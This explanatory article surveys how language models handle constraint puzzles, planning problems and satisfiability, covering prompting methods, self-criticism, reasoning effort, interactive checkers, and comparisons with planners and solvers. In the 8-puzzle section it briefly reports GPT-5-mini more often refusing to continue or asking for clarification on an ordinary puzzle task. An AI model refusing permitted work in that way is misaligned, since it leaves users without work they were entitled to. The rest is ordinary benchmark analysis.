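| Possible arrangements | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a thousand | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| A thousand to a million | 92% | 96% | 29% |
| A million to ten billion | 78% | 74% | 4% |
| More than ten billion | 43% | 29% | 1% |

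The figures for o1 are slightly flattering because they are the best of three runs, while the other models had one.

The researchers also ran Z3, a widely used solver, on each puzzle and counted its conflicts, the points where it hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. Most models had trouble with puzzles on which Z3 hit more than about 20 conflicts. Below that level, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning per conflict. Above about 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer even as the puzzles got harder. Twenty conflicts is a very short search for a solver, so these models were failing on puzzles that need little backtracking when it is done accurately.

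The decline is real, but its cause is less certain. Larger grids generally have both more conflicts and more clues to read, so the problem that made Heyman and Zylberberg's first study misleading may apply here too. Comparing puzzles with the same number of clues but different numbers of conflicts would help separate the difficulty of search from the difficulty of reading. The exact thresholds are out of date because they come from models available in early 2025.

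### What complexity theory predicts

Lin and colleagues note that their puzzles are NP-complete and infer that the amount of reasoning a model needs may grow exponentially with puzzle size. Similar arguments are common in discussions of why language models fail at search, but they go further than the theory supports.

NP-hardness is about how difficulty grows with puzzle size, so it can't explain why a model fails on a graph with eight points. With four colours, such a graph has only 65,536 possible colourings, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. For any fixed size, someone could in principle store every answer in a table. NP-hardness is also about the hardest puzzles of each size, and many large puzzles are easy.

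The argument that reasoning must grow exponentially with puzzle size used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. A computer can run a language model, and the work needed for each token grows only as a fixed power of the length of the text. If a model could solve every 3-SAT puzzle with n variables using a chain of thought that grew more slowly than exponentially in n, running it would solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, which the hypothesis ruled out.

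That hypothesis is false, so the argument fails. Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT even counts all the solutions, which is harder than finding one. As Szeider notes, a valid refutation also means that every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis, or its stronger version, rests on a false premise. A suitable transformer can imitate any algorithm by writing out steps, so it could in principle follow one of the new methods with a chain that grows more slowly than exponentially.

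The improvement is tiny, however. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

$$\exp\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

where n is the number of variables. The square root is what makes this slower than exponential growth, and it increases extremely slowly. To double it from its value at 100 variables, a puzzle would need 100 million.

A weaker argument survives because, as Popular AI pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), the refutation doesn't show that P equals NP. That question remains open. If P and NP differ, any model whose chain of thought grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size will fail on some large enough puzzles. We can't tell from the theory whether that happens at ten points or ten million, and the same limit applies to ordinary solvers. Running a solver on a particular puzzle and counting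 the conflicts is a more useful way to judge how hard it should be.

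## What changing the prompt can and cannot do

Prompting changes only the text given to a model, so the model still has to carry out every step itself. People use the word for four kinds of change, each of which could fix a different part of the failure.

| Change | Example for a colouring puzzle | Failure it could fix |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the task | Write the links as a table instead of a paragraph | Misreading |
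| Worked examples | Add three solved networks with every step written out | Missing method |
| A supplied algorithm | Add rules for choosing the next point and for going back after a dead end | Missing method |
| Self-criticism | Ask the model to check its answer against every link | Missing checks |

None of the four directly prevents slips in execution, such as copying a colour wrongly at step 60, although self-criticism might catch them afterwards.

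### Rewording the task

Changing the prompt helps most on tasks that models misread. For example, the Bridges puzzles in TopoBench became much easier for models when the board was a grid of numbers instead of a picture.

Adding a single sentence to a prompt can also raise or lower accuracy considerably, depending on what else the prompt contains. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested GPT-4-Turbo on nested arithmetic such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Telling the model that these results were single digits raised its accuracy from 24% to 46% when the prompt contained nothing else, and from 50% to 69% when it also contained worked examples. But when the prompt included the phrase "let's think step by step", the same sentence lowered accuracy from 56% to 43%.

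"Let's think step by step" works differently because it makes the model write more before answering. On coin-flip problems, it raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 56% to 96%, which fits the theory that written steps extend what a model can compute. But in *SymStep* (2026), step-by-step prompting solved every problem in a set of arithmetic word problems and did worse than answering directly on logic puzzles with many constraints. *SymStep* attributes the worse results to the model never comparing new statements with earlier ones, so contradictions accumulated. Reasoning models now write out steps without being told to, so the phrase helps them less.

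### Worked examples in Blocksworld

The main experiment in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* used a very easy version of Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Apple's researchers also used. Every block started on the table, and the goal was to build a single stack in a given order, so the model only had to place the blocks from the bottom up. The 261 puzzles had 3 to 20 blocks, while the examples in the prompts had two or three.

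| What the prompt added | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 19% | 10% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5% | 21% | 10% |
| Solved stacking puzzles without reasoning | 9% | 18% | 16% |
| An example explaining why each action is allowed and what it changes | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld puzzle: unstack everything, then rebuild | 51% | 37% | 37% |
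| Examples of a method for this kind of puzzle only | 59% | 41% | 25% |

In Stechly and colleagues' tests, a prompt showing a general method took GPT-4 from 4% to 51% and worked better than the narrow prompt for Claude. These results suggest that their conclusion, that only the narrowest prompts bring a meaningful improvement, is too strong. Examples that explained the rules without showing a method did little.

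Their other main finding, which is firmer, is that the gains faded quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, although the same method still applied. The researchers infer that the models were matching patterns rather than learning a procedure. But slips could also cause a decline, because a stack of 20 blocks takes 38 actions and any of them can go wrong.

To test the second explanation, they returned to the arithmetic problems and gave the models all 118 possible single-digit calculations with single-digit results, one at a time. The models got every one right, yet still failed on long expressions. This shows that the models knew the arithmetic, but not that they were equally reliable in the middle of a long chain, where Sinha and colleagues later found that accuracy per step can fall.

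A smaller result is better evidence that the model wasn't learning a procedure from the examples. On coin flips, GPT-4-Turbo scored 99% after correct worked examples and 97% after examples with incorrect reasoning. On joining the last letters of several words, it scored 51% and 48%. Prompting it with "Let's think step by step" and no examples worked about as well. On these tasks, the examples seem to have helped mainly by getting the model to write steps.

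*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that ordinary worked examples suit search badly because they usually go straight from the question to the answer, without showing how to abandon a bad choice. In the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, leading models copied the style of such examples but often failed to find a solution.

Better models then changed the Blocksworld results far more than any of these prompts had. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA, an established planning program, on standard benchmarks. According to the summary in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), the models produced valid plans for puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and some of those plans were 1,194 steps long.

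Strong models also seem to need worked examples less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that on maths problems, examples no longer improved the reasoning of strong recent models and mainly showed them how to format their answers.

### Supplying the method

The 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid, usually requires more planning than Blocksworld, which has a simple method that always works. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 boards of the 8-puzzle to solve without tools, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer. One prompt contained only the rules. Another added three solved boards, and a third showed the same boards solved by a search that favours moves bringing tiles closer to their goal positions.

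GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the rules alone, 22% with the solved boards and 30% with the search method. The gap between the last two is only four puzzles and could easily be chance, but the rise from 8% to 30% is less likely to be. So examples can still help a strong model on some puzzles. GPT-5-mini did worse with both kinds of example than with the rules alone, and more often refused to continue or asked for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle across all three prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

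Many attempts failed because of illegal moves, so the researchers also gave the models a list of the legal moves at each position and asked for the best one. No model solved any puzzle within 50 moves, although no 8-puzzle needs more than 31. A model given the legal moves still has to work out which one to choose. The set-up may also have made planning harder, because each prompt contained only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move.

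*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures in which they didn't have to choose the steps. Each prompt gave two numbers and a complete list of operations to follow, such as "add the first two results, then subtract the second". Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Accuracy was 24 percentage points lower when steps could use results from up to seven steps back than when they could use only the most recent.

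The averages mix models from 1.5 billion to more than a trillion parameters, so they don't show what the best one can do. The test also requires answers correct to three decimal places and keeps cases that involve division by zero or infinite values, so some failures may come from awkward arithmetic rather than from losing track of the procedure. Even so, having the whole method in the prompt didn't prevent a steep decline. Apple's researchers saw something similar when they supplied an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi.

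In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), language models failed at Sudoku in three text formats, even when the prompt suggested strategies. Reasoning models followed the strategies more systematically but had trouble revising a wrong inference. Each reasoning model was tested on only ten puzzles.

### Tree of Thoughts runs the search outside the model

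If a model can't carry out a backtracking search reliably, a program can do it instead. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, built such a system, which Schepanowski and Ling, among others, list as a prompting technique. For the Game of 24, it works like this:

1. The designers divide a solution into three equations, each of which replaces two numbers with one. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the equation 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10.
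2. A program sends the remaining numbers to GPT-4 and asks for possible next equations.
3. The program sends each resulting set of numbers back to GPT-4 and asks whether it can still make 24. GPT-4 answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program collects three ratings for each set.
4. The program keeps the five best partial solutions, drops the rest, and returns to step 2 until it has three equations.

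GPT-4 suggests equations and judges positions, but the program stores the alternatives and decides which to pursue. On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, 45% when the program kept only the best partial solution at each step, and 74% with the full system. Keeping alternatives matters because about 60% of the ordinary step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first equation.

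In the crossword experiment, the program filled a five-by-five grid one word at a time. It returned to the previous grid and tried another word whenever GPT-4 judged that a remaining clue had become impossible. The system got 60% of words right, compared with 20% without backtracking and 16% for GPT-4 with a step-by-step prompt. Most of the gain therefore came from the program's ability to go back, which no wording of the prompt provides.

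The model matters too, since GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the Game of 24 problems in the same system. Some of the gain may come from having many attempts. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 solved 42% of the same 100 games when it could guess up to 25 times and a program checked each guess.

### Asking the model to check itself

The best-known test of self-criticism comes from the same paper. GPT-4 tried to colour 100 small networks, and a second prompt asked it to check each answer. If GPT-4 found a fault, its criticism went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, a simple program judged the answers instead, by checking the colours at both ends of every link.

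| Method | Networks coloured correctly |
|---|---|
| One answer, no checking | 16% |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 2% |
| Program reports only whether the answer is right | 38% |
| Program names the first broken link | 37% |
| Program names every broken link | 34% |
| Same prompt up to 15 times, program accepts a correct answer | 40% |
| Same prompt up to 25 times, program accepts a correct answer | 44% |

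Checking its own answers lowered GPT-4's performance because it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and then moved on to worse ones. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, while a checker that rejected every answer would have been right 76% of the time.

More detailed criticism didn't help with colouring. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had already found in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* that the content of the criticism was largely irrelevant, even when it came from a correct solver. More attempts helped, combined with a reliable way to recognise a correct one, but the gain was smaller than the success rate on a single try would suggest. If GPT-4 had a 16% chance of solving any network on each try, 15 tries would solve about 93% of them. It solved 40%, so it must have kept failing on many of the same networks.

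In Blocksworld, by contrast, GPT-4's own criticism raised its score from 40% to 55%. With a correct checker, it scored 60% when the checker reported only right or wrong and 87% when the checker identified the first mistaken action, so detailed feedback can matter.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, found a much larger gain from self-criticism in Blocksworld. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, with 16 worked examples in the planning prompt and up to ten rounds of criticism. On puzzles with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model voted five times on each verdict. With a perfect outside checker, it reached 91.5%.

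They then tested the checking prompt with parts removed on 1,000 slightly larger puzzles. The first answers to these puzzles were right about 56% of the time.

| What the checking prompt contained | Accuracy after up to ten rounds |
|---|---|
| The rules, and a three-step check for every action | 79.5% |
| The three-step check without the rules | 74.4% |
| An instruction to verify each action | 64.0% |
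| An instruction to verify the plan with a chain of thought | 57.5% |

The three steps were to look up what the action requires, check that those conditions hold, and write out the new position. The self-criticism that worked was therefore a supplied algorithm for checking the plan by tracking state. A general request to verify the plan produced almost no improvement.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on satisfiability puzzles. Each model answered once, then was shown its answer and could revise it without outside feedback.

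| Model | First answer | After review | Correct answers spoiled, as a share of all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 65% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 83% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 93% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97% | 100% | 0% |

In 2024, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring, while these models kept almost all their correct answers. The comparison is loose because the puzzles differ, but newer models do seem able to check an answer against explicit rules. Checking may not explain the whole gain, since a review also lets the model reason for longer, and the study didn't compare it with a fresh second attempt.

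On questions without such clear rules, the same models sometimes changed many more correct answers to wrong ones, on up to 13% of all questions. *SciΠvot* (2026) found a similar problem with judgments about scientific projects in October 2026. When five recent models reviewed their answers without feedback, they corrected 422 errors and introduced 302. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0%, then fell to 42.3% after a second review.

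Models can also be better at correcting errors when an answer is presented as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a study by Tsui of 14 open models without long reasoning. On average, the models missed 64.5% of errors in their own output that they corrected when the same errors were presented as someone else's. Pasting an answer into a new conversation for review may therefore help, though the result doesn't cover reasoning models.

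### Many instructions at once

Constraint puzzles and many ordinary writing requests require an answer that satisfies every rule at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models in August 2026 on writing short texts while following 1 to 12 instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a letter or including certain words. Programs checked every instruction. The figures below for one and eight instructions are measured averages, and the others come from Vasileva's fitted curves.

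| Number of instructions | Chance of following each one | Chance of following all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 61% | 33% |
| 5 | 52% | 16% |
| 6 | 48% | 11% |
| 8 | 41% | 6% |
| 12 | 29% | 1% |

Each extra instruction cuts the chance of complete success by roughly a third. The fitted curve is smooth, although Vasileva calls the breakdown a phase transition and places it at five or six instructions. That range describes the best two models, with GPT-5.5 falling below 50% at seven instructions and Claude Opus 4.7 at six. Of the 15 models, 12 fell below 50% at three or fewer.

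Failures on different instructions were almost independent, so small chances of failing each one compound as instructions are added. But multiplying the averages in the table underestimates how often models follow every instruction. For eight instructions at 41% each, it gives less than one in a thousand, while the measured rate was 5.7%. Strong models and easy instructions account for much of the difference.

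Vasileva also tested three remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan first didn't help. Asking it to correct its answer raised the rate of complete success by 0 to 11.5 percentage points. Giving it five separate attempts, and counting a success if any of them worked, raised the rate by at most about 24 points. Independent attempts would have raised it by more than 50, but the models tended to repeat the same failures, as GPT-4 did with its colourings. Correction and retries let models handle at most one or two more instructions.

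The main test did not use chain-of-thought prompting, and Vasileva leaves open whether it or splitting up the task would help. Part of the models' apparent inability to follow more instructions came from the cap on output length. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three instructions to five when it had more room to write, without a planning prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when its output cap rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

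### Which changes are worth making

Rewording the prompt is worth trying first because it takes little effort and can remove most of the failures if the model is misreading the task. It won't help if the model reads the puzzle correctly but makes mistakes during the search.

Worked examples are now mainly useful for showing a strong model the answer format. They may still help on an unfamiliar puzzle, but the only way to know is to compare scores with and without them.

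Including an algorithm in the prompt helps when the model doesn't know a good method but can carry out each step reliably. For a long procedure or a backtracking search, it's better to have a program run the algorithm.

Self-criticism works when the answer must follow explicit rules and the prompt tells the model exactly how to check them. A vague request to look again can do nothing or make the answer worse. If a correct outside checker exists, it is better to use its result.

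## How far longer reasoning and rule-checking feedback go

Adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt makes a model write more, but the model mostly imitates the worked solutions in its training text, which usually leave out failed attempts. Reasoning modes come from additional training. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, let it write at length before answering, and adjust it to make the text that led to correct answers more likely. Waugh credits OpenAI's o-series models with introducing adjustable reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-R1 with showing that this kind of training can produce reasoning.

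### How a model learns to back up

In GRPO, a widely used version of this training, the model attempts the same puzzle several times. A program gives each attempt a reward r$_i$, for example 1 if it solved the puzzle and 0 if it didn't. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If one attempt in four succeeds, it scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in positively scored attempts more likely and those in negatively scored attempts less likely.

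Suppose the successful attempt at a colouring puzzle included the sentence "C has no colour left, so go back to D". Training makes such sentences more likely, even though nobody labelled them as useful, because attempts that contain them succeed more often. Over many puzzles, training strengthens a habit that makes no difference about as often as it weakens it. A model can therefore learn to check a position and abandon a bad choice without anyone writing examples.

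If every attempt fails, however, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. This training is therefore least useful where a model scores near zero, unless easier puzzles give it some early successes. The training software that Waugh published with Pencil Puzzle Bench gives a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle. Waugh suggests developers could also reward moves that reduce the number of broken rules. That would let a model learn from failed attempts, though it might also reward positions that break no rules but cannot lead to a solution.

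### What more effort changed on 300 pencil puzzles

Pencil Puzzle Bench, from March 2026, has 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, with five short, five medium and five long ones of each kind. Waugh chose them from a collection of 62,231 on a Japanese website whose users share puzzles but rarely post solutions. An ordinary solving program confirmed that every puzzle has exactly one solution, so none is too hard for a computer.

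Waugh tested 51 models, counting each effort setting as a separate model. In the one-shot mode, a model received the rules, a solved example and the board as text, and had to return a complete list of moves without using tools. In the interactive mode, it could make moves on a stored board and have a program check them. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, with costs averaged per attempt.

| Reasoning effort | One-shot: solved out of 300 | One-shot: requests that failed | One-shot: cost | Interactive: solved | Interactive: cost |
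|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (0.33%) | 0 | – | 0 of 30 | $0.61 |
| Low | 7 (2.3%) | 0 | $0.07 | 3 of 30 | $0.60 |
| Medium | 28 (9.3%) | 0 | $0.47 | 7 of 30 | $2.81 |
| High | 62 (20.7%) | 3 | $1.07 | 11 of 30 | $7.30 |
| Highest | 81 (27.0%) | 132 | $3.76 | 47 of 84 | $9.74 |

Since the prompt stayed the same, the one-shot gain from 1 puzzle to 81 came from reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 improved similarly, from 1 puzzle without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for its reasoning mode, to 82 with it. Raising the effort setting also improved scores more than two model updates did. At medium effort, GPT-5 solved 6.0% of the puzzles, GPT-5.1 7.7% and GPT-5.2 9.3%. GPT-5.2's score more than doubled when it moved from medium to high effort.

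The score at the highest effort is hard to interpret because 132 requests, or 44%, failed before returning an answer. (Waugh's text gives 35%, but the full results list 132 failures.) All the failures came after one to four hours, so the most likely cause is a time limit on the provider's servers. GPT-5.2 solved 48% of the puzzles it answered. With unlimited time, it would have solved between 27% and 71% of the full set, probably well below 71% because the unanswered puzzles were probably harder than average.

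Accuracy also varied by kind of puzzle. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), the best one-shot score was 93.3% on Norinori, in which the player shades cells in pairs, but 20.0% on Sudoku. No model solved any of the puzzles in three other categories.

The number of moves in the solution explains only about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle, compared with about 38% for how well a standard compression program can shorten the list of moves. Waugh interprets this as evidence that compressible solutions contain repeated patterns, which a model can continue once it has found them. Some of this reflects differences between the kinds of puzzle, but it fits the earlier evidence that a long solution can be easy if each move follows a simple rule.

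### A checker that reports broken rules

In the interactive mode, the model can make one or more moves, request a more detailed description of the board, start again or give up. It can also run a program that checks the board and reports which rule it breaks and where, for example that two shaded cells are adjacent. If the model stops before solving the puzzle, the harness prompts it to continue.

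The checker only reports broken rules. It doesn't search for a solution or show whether the current position can still lead to one. In the path A-B-C-D from the first example, suppose A and D are red and B is blue. A checker would find no broken rule, because no two linked points share a colour, even though neither colour works for C. If the model then colours C red, the checker reports a clash between C and D. If it colours C blue, the clash is between B and C. Either way, the model still has to work out where it went wrong, and in the second case the report leaves out D, the choice that has to change.

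Even this limited help coincided with large gains for some models. These comparisons use the same puzzles in both modes.

| Model | Puzzles | Solved in one shot | Solved interactively | Interactive runs that ended in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 84 | 17 (20.2%) | 47 (56.0%) | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 84 | 24 (28.6%) | 28 (33.3%) | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking | 30 | 0 | 9 (30.0%) | 20 |

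Errors here are timeouts and other technical failures, which count as unsolved. They make GPT-5.2's gain hard to attribute to the checker. One-shot mode puts all the reasoning into a single request, which often timed out, while interactive mode spreads it over many requests. With more time, GPT-5.2 might have solved some of the 30 extra puzzles in one shot.

The comparison is cleaner for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with a context window of about a million tokens, because none of its runs ended in errors. Without extended thinking, it solved none of the 300 puzzles in one shot and 11 of 30 interactively. But in the interactive mode it also had a stored board and did far more work, with the average cost per attempt rising from $0.08 to $14.11. Waugh didn't test a version with the same budget and stored board but no rule checks, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the feedback.

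Some models also fail to benefit from feedback. Of the 48 models that Waugh tested interactively, 21 solved no puzzles, including GPT-5.2 (without reasoning), o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o cost an average of $55.57 per attempt and solved none of its 30 puzzles.

The median interactive attempt took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest took 1,221 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking solved one of its 30 puzzles. Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026) describes a replay in which Sonnet 4.5 needed 214 tool calls and 62 resets to solve a puzzle. The resets suggest that it had trouble finding which choice to undo.

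The tests cost about $28,000 in total, not counting some of the cost of runs that ended in errors. At the highest effort, GPT-5.2 cost about $14 per puzzle solved in one shot and $17 per puzzle solved interactively.

In March 2026, 49% of the 300 puzzles had not been solved by any model in either mode. That figure is probably out of date, because a November 2026 copy of the leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 97.6% and GPT-5.5 at 83.3%, each in its best mode. Of the puzzle sets that Waugh used, only the 84-puzzle set can produce a score of 97.6% (82 solved), so Fable 5's score is almost certainly interactive and comparable with GPT-5.2's 56.0%. GPT-5.5's score could come from the sets of 30, 84 or 300, so we can't tell its mode from the score. Neither score shows how much of the full benchmark these models can solve in one shot.

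### Reasoning models against planning programs

Planning problems allow a direct comparison between reasoning models and planners, the specialised programs people would otherwise use. A planner receives a formal description of a starting position, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

The 2026 version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* compares language models without tools against three planners on 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains. The models received the formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core. A program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of its length.

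Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three planners. GPT-5 solved 205 and the older planner LAMA solved 204. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 157.

The researchers then replaced all the names in the problems, such as the action name "drive", with random strings. This changed neither the structure of the problems nor the planners' results. In the table, the first number for each model is with the normal names and the second is with the random ones.

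| Domain | Best of the three planners | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restack blocks) | 29 | 19 → 3 | 21 → 12 | 34 → 31 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 31 | 33 → 28 | 38 → 33 | 44 → 40 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 21 | 5 → 0 | 10 → 3 | 25 → 18 |
| Miconic (carry passengers in a lift) | 45 | 27 → 14 | 35 → 28 | 36 → 35 |
| Rovers (plan work for planetary rovers) | 34 | 9 → 5 | 14 → 10 | 16 → 15 |
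| Sokoban (push boxes to targets) | 22 | 10 → 0 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 38 | 38 → 34 | 45 → 38 | 45 → 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages by truck) | 33 | 16 → 9 | 27 → 21 | 30 → 34 |
| Total | 253 | 157 → 93 | 205 → 152 | 245 → 231 |

With the normal names, planners did better than every model in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. The gap was widest in Rovers, where the best planner solved more than twice as many problems as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did best in domains with repetitive actions, such as Childsnack and Spanner.

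Gemini leads overall only when compared with one planner at a time. Using the best planner for each domain would solve 253 problems, eight more than Gemini. Someone could run all three planners, since they typically solve these problems within seconds on one processor core. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory.

With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved about two fifths fewer problems and GPT-5 about a quarter fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved less than 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it still recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. It never recognised the other four domains. The number of problems it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition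 were the main reason for its success, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

Gemini wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Longer reasoning seems to partly make up for the lack of meaningful names.

GPT-5 also produced a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. A model needs to be about 99.96% accurate per step to have an even chance of completing a plan that long without a mistake. The plan is strong evidence against a general ceiling of 19 to 31 steps, but weaker evidence about search ability, because the lift in Miconic can always serve passengers one at a time. The models had more trouble in Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make a puzzle unsolvable.

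Of the 360 problems, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The researchers think training for reasoning probably caused the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, although the two models differ in other ways. The comparison covers only problems in which any valid plan will do, and planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

### Right once and right every time

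Most of the pencil-puzzle and planning scores come from a single attempt at each problem, so they don't show whether a model would succeed again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers over repeated tries and close variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a 97% chance of answering correctly on each of four independent tries would get all four right about 89% of the time. Occasional slips would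 therefore produce much of the drop, even in a model that can answer every question.

Models fail these questions more often than they fail simple tasks in general, because the designers started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But the difference between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly matters for puzzles too. A user with a program that can check answers can reject a wrong one and try again, while a user without one needs a model that is right every time.

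In the study, extra reasoning improved results on visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, far less than results on text and symbols. A likely reason is that reasoning can't recover a detail the model failed to take in from the picture. Pencil Puzzle Bench gave models the boards as text, so its large gains from reasoning effort may not carry over to puzzles presented as images.

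### When more reasoning makes results worse

Longer reasoning can lower accuracy if a model replaces correct answers with wrong ones. As with checking the steps of a long chain, the harm depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose another round of review corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers but changes 5% of its right ones to wrong. Accuracy then rises if it started below 80% and falls if it started above. For example, it would rise from 60% to 65%, but fall from 90% to 87.5%. The same amount of extra reasoning can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

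In SciΠvot's test of judgments about scientific projects, a second review undid part of the gain from the first. This should be less likely with constraint puzzles, because their explicit rules make a finished answer easier to check, as in the satisfiability tests by Stav and colleagues.

Pencil Puzzle Bench offers no convincing evidence that higher effort settings hurt performance, though several of its results appear to show this. Waugh points out that Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 9 of 30 puzzles interactively at its default effort and only 7 at maximum effort. That difference is small, and 20 runs at default effort and 18 at maximum ended in errors. In one-shot mode, the model solved one puzzle at each setting for about the same cost, so raising the effort seems to have changed little when extended thinking was off.

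Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 of the 300 puzzles at minimal effort and 9 at high effort, a difference that could also be chance. Both settings cost about $0.09 per attempt, so the model probably did a similar amount of reasoning in each. Effort settings with the same name can have very different effects in different models, so a fair test of longer reasoning has to include the number of tokens each model wrote.

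Comparing a model's short and long answers can also be misleading about the effect of length. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more and solved fewer problems when random names replaced the meaningful ones in the planning domains, but the renaming explains both changes.

The benchmark gives better evidence of the practical drawbacks of longer reasoning. At its highest effort, GPT-5.2 solved 19 more puzzles than at high effort, but each one-shot attempt cost three and a half times as much and 132 requests returned no answer. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version, solved only 29 of the 300 puzzles, and 134 of its requests failed. It solved 17% of the puzzles it answered, compared with 21% for the standard model at high effort. Someone who needs an answer within an hour may therefore do better with a lower setting, even if the highest one would eventually solve more.

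## Handing the search to code and solvers

A solver does the search for the model, which would otherwise have to do it itself, even with longer reasoning or a checker that reports broken rules. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, the solver returned the finished answer. Usually, though, the model has to describe the puzzle to a general solver, and that description can be wrong.

### From a puzzle to a list of clauses

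Many solvers accept satisfiability problems, which consist of clauses and true-or-false variables. A clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. For example, a model could write the puzzle of colouring the four-point path A-B-C-D with two colours in this form and hand it to a solver.

1. **Read the puzzle.** There are four points, two colours and three links: A-B, B-C and C-D.
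2. **Choose the variables.** Each pairing of a point with a colour gets one, so $A_r$ is true if A is red and $A_b$ is true if A is blue. That makes 8 variables.
3. **Write the constraints.** The rules become 14 clauses, in which ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Rule | Clauses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Every point has a colour | $A_r \lor A_b$, and the same for B, C and D | 4 |
| No point has both colours | $\lnot A_r \lor \lnot A_b$, and the same for B, C and D | 4 |
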